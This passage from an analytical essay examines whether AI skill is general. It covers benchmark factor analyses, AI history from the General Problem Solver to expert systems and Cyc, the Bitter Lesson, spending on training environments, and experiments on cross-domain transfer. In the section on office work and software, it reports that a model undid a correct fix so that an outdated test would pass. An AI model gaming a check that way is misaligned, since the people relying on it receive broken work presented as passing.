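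The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positively correlated, so the pattern may still mean something. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. The same two pairs had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed only the time trend, a step that doesn't force any correlation to be negative. This suggests difficult reasoning and routine execution are somewhat separate. But even the least related pair, school arithmetic and advanced science, correlated at 0.47 in that analysis, so models that were better at one still tended to be better at the other. Parallel analysis didn't support a second component in any group large enough to test.

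### Deep and contingent readings

Greg Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). On the deep reading, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and when they raise it, the model improves at everything. On the contingent reading, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes completely different work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

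The deep reading resembles Spearman's explanation of human intelligence, in which a general ability contributes to performance on every test. Thomson used dice to show that scores can also correlate without a general ability if the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. On the contingent reading, scores can correlate even if the tests share no mental processes.

Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same whether a model has one general ability or many separate ones. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

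His own evidence comes from a component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated missing scores from similar cases. The first component gave positive weight to a wide range of benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation. That is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because the benchmarks were more varied. Parallel analysis put a second component on the border between a real pattern and noise.

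| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
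| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The models with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a long series of actions with software tools, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because improvement in one area had apparently not brought equal improvement in the other.

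Burnham thinks the money developers spend on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent reading. A company would have less reason to pay for practice tasks in each industry if one ability improved everything. This isn't decisive, because a task made for one industry might also improve performance in others. The truth could also lie between the two readings. If training on code improved legal work by a tenth as much as it improved coding, developers would still want to buy legal data, but the middle claim would be true.

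### Is agentic skill separate?

If agentic benchmarks formed a separate dimension, that could be evidence for or against a general steering skill. Office work and running a factory have different goals and need different knowledge, so if models good at one were usually good at the other, beyond what their general scores predicted, they might share a steering skill that exams don't measure. But research-level mathematics also requires choosing subgoals and abandoning failed approaches, and it lies at the opposite end of Burnham's component. A dimension like his would therefore divide steering into at least two parts.

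The shared part might also consist of fairly basic skills that most agentic benchmarks require, such as issuing commands to software, reading the results and keeping track of a long record. Someone who had just learned to use a computer would likewise get better at accounting and at booking travel, mostly because both involve using a computer.

Analyses from 2026 give little support to a separate agentic dimension. Zhu used 12 benchmarks, four of which tested professional work or the use of tools over several steps. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, these four correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis indicated only one factor, with or without adjustment for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks grouped together, but the factors were closely related.

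Zhu also tried to predict each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors helped with the academic benchmarks too, so they weren't capturing something found only in agentic work. The three factors' advantage disappeared with methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall.

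In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the entries missing. Two factors were enough to predict hidden scores about as well as possible. A model's scores on five benchmarks, none involving long agentic tasks, predicted its other scores with a typical error of about four percentage points.

Claude models were again prominent at one end of the second factor, along with coding and long-document benchmarks. Agentic web search was at the other end with competition mathematics, whereas in Burnham's analysis agentic tasks and advanced mathematics were at opposite ends. If the second dimension were a basic division between steering and other abilities, it should not depend this much on the choice of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it may instead reflect how much each model was trained on the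 kinds of task in the benchmarks.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examines 54 benchmarks run in a framework for testing agents. When eight models used the same harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work), the first component accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. Across 16 combinations of models and harnesses, the first component's share fell to 67%, and a second component, which reflected the choice of harness, accounted for 10%. So some of what looks like a model's skill at steering comes from its harness.

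Performance on long tasks also follows the general trend. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. *PACE* (2026) suggests that agentic scores might be predictable from simpler tests because fixing a fault in a real program involves planning, writing code and checking it, which cheaper benchmarks already measure. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from shared subproblems. But newer models are better at planning, coding and completing long tasks, so the scores would be correlated even if developers had trained each skill separately.

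### From correlation to training

The middle claim is about what happens to one model when developers train it on something new. Correlations between finished models can't establish this and can be misleading in either direction.

Suppose every developer has 100 units of training to divide between coding and law. Each unit raises the skill it is meant for by 1 point and the other skill by half a point, a large amount of transfer. A developer who puts all 100 units into coding gets 100 points in coding and 50 in law. Putting them all into law gives the reverse, and an even split gives 75 in each. Across developers who divide their training differently, the two skills have a correlation of −1 despite the transfer. If instead there is no transfer, but developers have different amounts of training and always divide it equally, the correlation is +1.

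The choice of models also limits what we can learn about the strong claim. Stockfish can't take a law exam, so it isn't in any of these analyses. Epoch AI normally requires each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, and warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they excel in their own field. Companies built most of the sampled models to be good at many things, so the samples can't show that a narrow expert is impossible.

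To better test the deep reading, Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted from psychology come fairly close to being such benchmarks. In one, a model must search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves. In another, it must sort cards by a rule that it works out from feedback and that changes without warning. The third uses Raven's matrices, a well-known kind of pattern puzzle.

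Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. This is some evidence that general capability extends to unfamiliar tasks, including ones that involve steering. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

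## General methods and domain knowledge in the history of AI

AI researchers argued about generality long before they had benchmark scores to correlate. In the late 1950s, many hoped that one good method of reasoning would work in every field. By the late 1970s, the prevailing approach was to give a program detailed knowledge of a single field. Since about 2012, opinion has shifted back toward general methods, though these are now mostly methods of learning.

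### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the first version of their General Problem Solver in 1957. It used means-ends analysis, choosing actions that reduced the difference between the current state and the goal. According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, it could in principle solve any problem expressed as formal statements leading from premises to a conclusion. In the 1960s George Ernst and Newell extended it from logic and trigonometry to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. These tasks all have precise rules and an exact goal.

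Even tasks like these become unmanageable as they get longer. A program that can apply any of 12 rules at each step and checks a billion sequences a second can try every 10-step sequence in about a minute, but trying every 20-step sequence would take about 120,000 years. The General Problem Solver avoided most of this search with its table of differences and actions, but nobody knew how to write such a table for diagnosing a fever.

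Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed much of the field's disappointing record on how quickly the number of possibilities grows as problems get larger. Britain then cut most of its funding for AI research.

### Expert systems

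Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, thought that programs lacked knowledge. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 structures, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break to rule out most candidates, then predicted the fragments that each remaining one would produce. For some families of molecules, it did about as well as expert chemists.

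MYCIN, which Feigenbaum's colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was roughly that if an infection is in the bloodstream, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from the possible diagnoses to determine which facts it needed, and prompted the doctor for them.

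In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer had written some.

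| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight raters, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
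| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. MYCIN never missed an infection, and it recommended few drugs. The patients' own doctors never missed an infection either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

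Yu and colleagues attributed the result largely to MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis, which was more complete than most doctors'. MYCIN never overlooked a rare disease, and its rules included recommendations too recent to be in any textbook. But this knowledge was of little use for other diseases. When a user asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, MYCIN listed the three kinds of infection it could treat, which didn't include pneumonia.

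The method of reasoning did work in other fields. The Stanford team removed the medical rules, called the remaining program EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN", and added rules for new subjects. One of the resulting systems interpreted breathing tests, and another advised engineers on using structural analysis software. Experts in each subject had to supply the rules, without which EMYCIN could do nothing.

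Companies built many such expert systems in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. Enthusiasm faded late in the decade because experts often couldn't put what they knew into rules, and large collections of rules were expensive to keep up to date.

### Cyc

Expert systems also gave absurd answers to problems outside their subject. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat often gave the example of a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. He thought such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it all down. Its staff entered facts too obvious for an encyclopaedia, such as that a person can't be in two places at once and that people stop buying things when they die. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

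Over the following decades, Cyc's staff entered tens of millions of statements. The system found some commercial uses, but it never learned from reading well enough to replace manual entry. Language models later learned much common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as rules. Cyc is therefore good evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but not against the view that competence requires an enormous amount of knowledge.

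### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson defended Cyc when he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog in late 2008. He thought AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated clever system design. He expected AI to become capable through many separately built skills, which different groups would improve and trade, much as companies do with other software. Yudkowsky expected a system with a good general design to acquire most of its knowledge itself.

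Yudkowsky had explained why in an essay the year before. He imagined a world where nobody understands addition and engineers build calculators by entering sums one at a time, such as seven plus six equals thirteen. The calculators fail on any sum not yet entered, and experts conclude that the calculators need more facts. Covering every pair of numbers below 1,000 takes a million entries, but the rule for addition fits on a postcard and covers them all. The analogy works for any field with a similarly compact rule. It is less convincing for DENDRAL's chemistry, where people had to learn from experiments how each family of molecules breaks apart.

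OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had been trained only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that Hanson's view implied that something like GPT-3 shouldn't exist, and that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was. He still doubted that making such models larger would be enough to produce a true general intelligence. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he also counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that reasoning and the pursuit of goals are closely linked, because GPT-3 could reason a fair amount without being much of an agent.

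In 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, Hanson still thought it very unlikely that a single innovation would suddenly make one AI far better at nearly everything.

GPT-3 seems to count against the prediction that people would have to build each competence separately. It counts much less against Hanson's emphasis on content, since OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same network could have done nothing without that text. GPT-3 was also weak evidence about steering, because its breadth was mostly in prediction.

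### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known case for general methods comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He describes a pattern with four parts:

1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
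2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and adding an expert's knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computation would. A general program will catch up in less than seven years. After 20 years, the same money will buy about 1,000 times as much computation, while the expert's knowledge will still be worth a factor of ten.

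Besides chess and Go, he cites a speech recognition competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used much more computation beat them. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learned from examples later did much better.

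The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still building in knowledge, but in different places. Most vision networks of the time used convolution, which their human designers had chosen to build in. Convolution applies the same small detector to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat on the left doesn't have to learn it again on the right. Sutton mentions convolution but treats it as a minor exception.

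Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that computation can't replace data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, but a company testing a drug on 200 patients can't get data on more patients by buying more computers, so assumptions about biology may help a lot. The lesson also concerns the long run, and a hospital that needs a program this year may do best to use an expert's knowledge, as Sutton in effect concedes.

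Sutton also chose his own examples, though later evidence outside them tends to support him. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed the lesson. However, Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is only about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms must therefore explain much of the improvement, but they may be just as general as the old ones.

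In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton describes the contents of minds as endlessly complex and wants people to build in only the methods that can discover those contents. People sometimes cite the essay as if it showed that intelligence itself is simple, which is nearly the opposite of what he says. His view is compatible with a system that learns thousands of separate skills, each full of details that are useless for the others.

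### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains an unusually direct comparison of a hand-built strategy with general training. The models are old now, but few companies publish comparisons like this. The starting point was o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made a version called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It gave o1 further training on programming problems and added a strategy designed by people:

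1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs, run the programs on them, and group those that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups by how many tests their programs fail and by a learned estimate of their quality, using weights tuned on earlier contests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

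The later model o3 had more reinforcement learning but no such strategy. OpenAI rated the models on simulated contests from the website Codeforces.

| System | Rating | Share of human competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training in long reasoning | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the published tests | 2092 | 96% |
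| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

The strategy added 407 points, about three times as many as the extra training on programming did, but o3 scored 510 points higher still. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a competitor with that lead should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold, but it couldn't reliably select them. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, generated only 1,024 programs for each, and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. These submissions scored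 396.

During training, o3 also learned to check its work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs on small cases. This resembles the second step of the hand-built strategy, but OpenAI's engineers hadn't programmed it in.

The result fits Sutton's pattern well, including the early benefit of built-in knowledge. But the comparison has several confounds. OpenAI used much more computation to train o3, and the version that took the olympiad test had newer training data. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the old strategy added. According to SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science*, both models started from GPT-4o, so better pretraining probably doesn't explain the gain.

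Strategies designed by people are still useful to developers with weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. This brought a freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* described an even more specialised process that used selected contest problems, synthetic examples, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of the model's programs.

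The comparison also provides little evidence about whether skill at steering outcomes is general. OpenAI's developers gave o3 no contest strategy, but much of its reinforcement learning was probably on programming, so it may have learned a specialist's habits through practice. OpenAI reports that o3 also did much better than o1 at fixing bugs in real software, a different kind of task but still programming.

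### Paying for practice in each industry

AI companies now spend heavily on giving their models practice in particular fields. They buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act, along with tasks and a way to grade the results. One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as making a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, reported that mathematics and programming came first, but that demand was growing fast for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that practice on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

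A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Total spending is harder to establish. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and would spend three to five times as much in 2026. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts at SemiAnalysis expected the leading labs' budgets for data of all kinds to exceed $10 billion in 2026.

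Revenue figures show that the demand is real. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (large models such as Claude and GPT). These figures come from a financial document described by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The total covers far more than environments; it includes experts' ratings of models' answers. In October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated office software, in July.

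Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a financial interest in this claim, which he made while announcing $750 million of new investment in Mercor, a seller of such knowledge. His customers' willingness to pay is better evidence, and it suggests that general training still leaves out much of what each profession requires.

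But the amounts are small compared with what the companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, even $1 billion a year for environments would be only about 2.5% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure.

The prices also allow a rough estimate of the cost of adding a field. Suppose a company buys one elaborate software replica for $300,000 and 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 for the computation used to train on each task, which adds $2.4 million and brings the total to $4.7 million. That might not be enough to master a profession, but if it were, a leading model that couldn't yet do the work could be trained to do it for a few million dollars.

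### General methods and specialised skills

In AI, a method can work in many domains even if skill in one doesn't improve skill in another. This is true of expert systems as well as game-playing programs. EMYCIN applied rules about lungs and rules about buildings in the same way, but each system built with it had rules for only one of these subjects. Reinforcement learning is a far more powerful method, and companies can use it to train one model in law, accounting and programming. That model will be broadly skilled whether or not learning law helped it with accounting.

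So the success of general methods supports the weak claim but doesn't establish the middle one. We would also need to know whether a second field takes less training to learn after the first. Suppose a model with no training in law needs 1,000 practice tasks to learn accounting. If an otherwise identical model trained in law needs only 400, its legal training has carried over, but if it also needs 1,000, there has been no carryover. A company's total spending could be the same in either case, because it might use the savings to train the model in more fields.

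## Does training in one domain improve steering in another

An experiment could show whether training in law helps with accounting, which spending figures can't. The warehouse test of the middle claim compares a model that has learned to prove theorems with an untrained copy. A third copy, trained to negotiate, would help explain any improvement. If the negotiator improves as much as the theorem-prover, whatever carried over isn't specific to mathematics. It might be general skill at steering or something more mundane.

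A higher score in another domain might only reflect a change in answer format. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test but puts only half of its answers where the marking program looks for them, so it scores 30%. Training on almost anything that rewards putting the answer in the right place could double the score without making the model any better at the problems. Training can also teach a model to write more before it answers, which gives it more computation, so a fair test would allow every copy the same amount of computation. The theorem-proving problems might also happen to include some about stock control, so the two domains would overlap. The closest studies address only some of these issues.

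### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with pretraining but little or no post-training, only on mathematics. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

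| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Everyday tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have helped with everything, while imitation damaged everyday skills. But about two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain in other reasoning comes from a single test of planning questions, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That rise is weaker evidence for the middle claim than it looks, because a third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, reached 69.3 on ACPBench even though its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3. It can't have got much planning skill from mathematics it had hardly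 learned, so all three copies had probably just learned to answer in the expected form. On the other three reasoning tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 after reinforcement learning and only to 37.5 after imitation.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Most models' gains in mathematics did not transfer to other subjects, though models trained with reinforcement learning did better. The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes this advantage to learning from the model's own attempts, whether or not the training uses rewards.

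Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Barriers* that even the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other domains inconsistently, and can vanish when the new domain needs a different kind of reasoning. They also checked one model every 100 steps as it trained on mathematics. After the first 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. Both the gain and the loss grew with more training, then levelled off.

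### Six reasoning domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, came closer to the ideal design. They made copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. To reduce the effect of answer format, they gave every copy the same instructions and trained each until its scores levelled off. They also checked that the larger model, which was already better at following instructions before this training, showed the same pattern.

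Training in other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless a copy of the model had trained on them. Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains improved scores on the easier tests much more than on the harder ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar split. Only models trained on logic problems reached about 97% on the logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science mostly stayed around 30%.

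This is evidence against large transfer. Solving logic puzzles requires keeping track of constraints, checking for contradictions and abandoning bad guesses, which are also useful habits in mathematics. If practice at mathematics had greatly improved those habits in general, it should have helped with the puzzles.

Answer format can also hide transfer. Cheng and colleagues compared their own 32-billion-parameter model, which had trained on all six domains, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics specialist built from the same base model. On a mathematics competition, the specialist scored 47.5 and their model scored 34.9. On zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about, for example, which neighbour owns the zebra), the specialist scored only 0.5 and their model scored 45.2. Since the scoring gave partial credit, even guesses should have earned more than 0.5. The specialist may not have written its answers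 in a form the marking program could read.

In one comparison, training on harder mathematics problems reduced transfer to programming. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics and another mostly on hard problems. The second copy scored 5.9 points higher on the competition but 9.2 points lower on a set of simple programming problems.

### From games to mathematics

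*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tasks much less like the test. The models played noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Each model learned by reinforcement learning while playing against itself, and this training included no mathematics problems. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

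After training on games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from an average score of 34.0 to 44.5, and a larger Qwen base model from 39.5 to 49.6. A copy of the smaller model trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger player reached only 39.7. The researchers found examples of the models using habits from the games in mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

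Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller model's score to 43.4, achieving about 90% of the total gain. A game with three cards can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. A version of Llama already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points from the three games. The Qwen base models may have mostly been learning to reason at length and give a clear answer, which the Llama model could already do. But a model with earlier training in reasoning reportedly also benefited, so this may be only part of the explanation.

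### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Answering exam questions involves little steering, so experiments on agents are more relevant. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained each copy of a model in one of five simulated environments and tested it in all five. Depending on the environment, the agent had to buy a product from a web shop, answer questions with a search engine, craft items in a game, do household tasks, or move around a grid. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each copy's score in its training environment in bold.

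| Trained on | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shopping | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| Grid | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

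Copies of a model, each trained in one environment, scored higher in unfamiliar environments in 15 of 20 cases. Their average gain there was 3.4 points, about a twelfth of their average gain in the environments they had trained in. The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment was in shopping, by the copy trained on search. The untrained model had typed whole instructions into the shop's search bar, while this copy had learned the useful but fairly specific skill of looking for key details.

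The largest drop in performance came when the agent trained in the grid environment was tested on shopping. Xi and colleagues explain that the grid environment listed the available actions at every step, so the agent came to depend on the list and had trouble producing valid actions in the shop.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found that training in one environment mostly hurt performance in others. They trained the model in one of four environments and tested it in the others, where 16 of 18 scores fell and the remaining two rose by less than two points. For example, training on shopping lowered one version's success rate at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. Some of the losses may be forgetting, because the researchers had given the models practice in some of the test environments beforehand.

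The harm was smaller when an environment required long plans and gave the agent a lot to read. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other abilities better than training on the more realistic household tasks did. Adding irrelevant details to an environment's descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, usually reduced the harm too. With such details in the shop, the household score fell only to 17.8%. Training without them seems to encourage narrow solutions like Alice's memorised routes, which become less reliable when irrelevant details are added.

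### Between office work and software

The best evidence that steering itself transfers comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training environments. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, which included spreadsheets, calendars and web research but no software engineering. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests an agent's ability to fix faults and add features in real programs.

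The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at the software tasks, compared with 37.5% for the original model, and a smaller share of its lookups repeated material it had already seen. One task was to change how a program read certain characters. The original model made the change correctly, then undid it to pass an old test that checked for the previous behaviour. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date. The original model made a similar mistake in an office task about course schedules, where it noted that a course broke a rule but later chose it while fixing a different problem.

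These are failures of error correction and of holding a goal in mind, two of the parts of steering most likely to be general. The increase in testing is good evidence that a habit of checking can carry over from office work to software, but weaker evidence that the model became better at recognising errors. Ritchie and colleagues examined the 77 software tasks that only the trained model solved. They didn't examine the tasks that only the original model solved, of which there must have been about 35, since the trained model's net gain was about 42.

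*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes the same training run and gives more reasons for caution. The office tasks included typing commands to a computer in a terminal, which software engineers do all the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied Kimi's working habits. The reward also gave some credit for using tools and finishing normally, even when the work was poor. There was only one training run, and no copy of the model got the same amount of training on software tasks for comparison.

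Training models on software tasks doesn't reliably improve their other work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only programming and search did not improve performance on three benchmarks of general tool use, while training on a wide variety of artificial tasks did. But *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that large-scale programming training improved its model's mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic work. That model had already learned from millions of examples covering all of these areas, so the programming training may have strengthened skills it had recently acquired. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a shorter stage of software training raised one software score by 2.2 points and left mathematics and instruction-following almost unchanged.

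Transfer is easier to find between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that training a model on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on all six outside benchmarks, each of which involved programming or terminals. On one with very long tasks, its score rose from 5% to 25%. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that training in a simulated customer-support department raised scores on three outside benchmarks by 4.5 to 7.4 points, with the largest gain in retail customer service.

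### From short tasks to long ones

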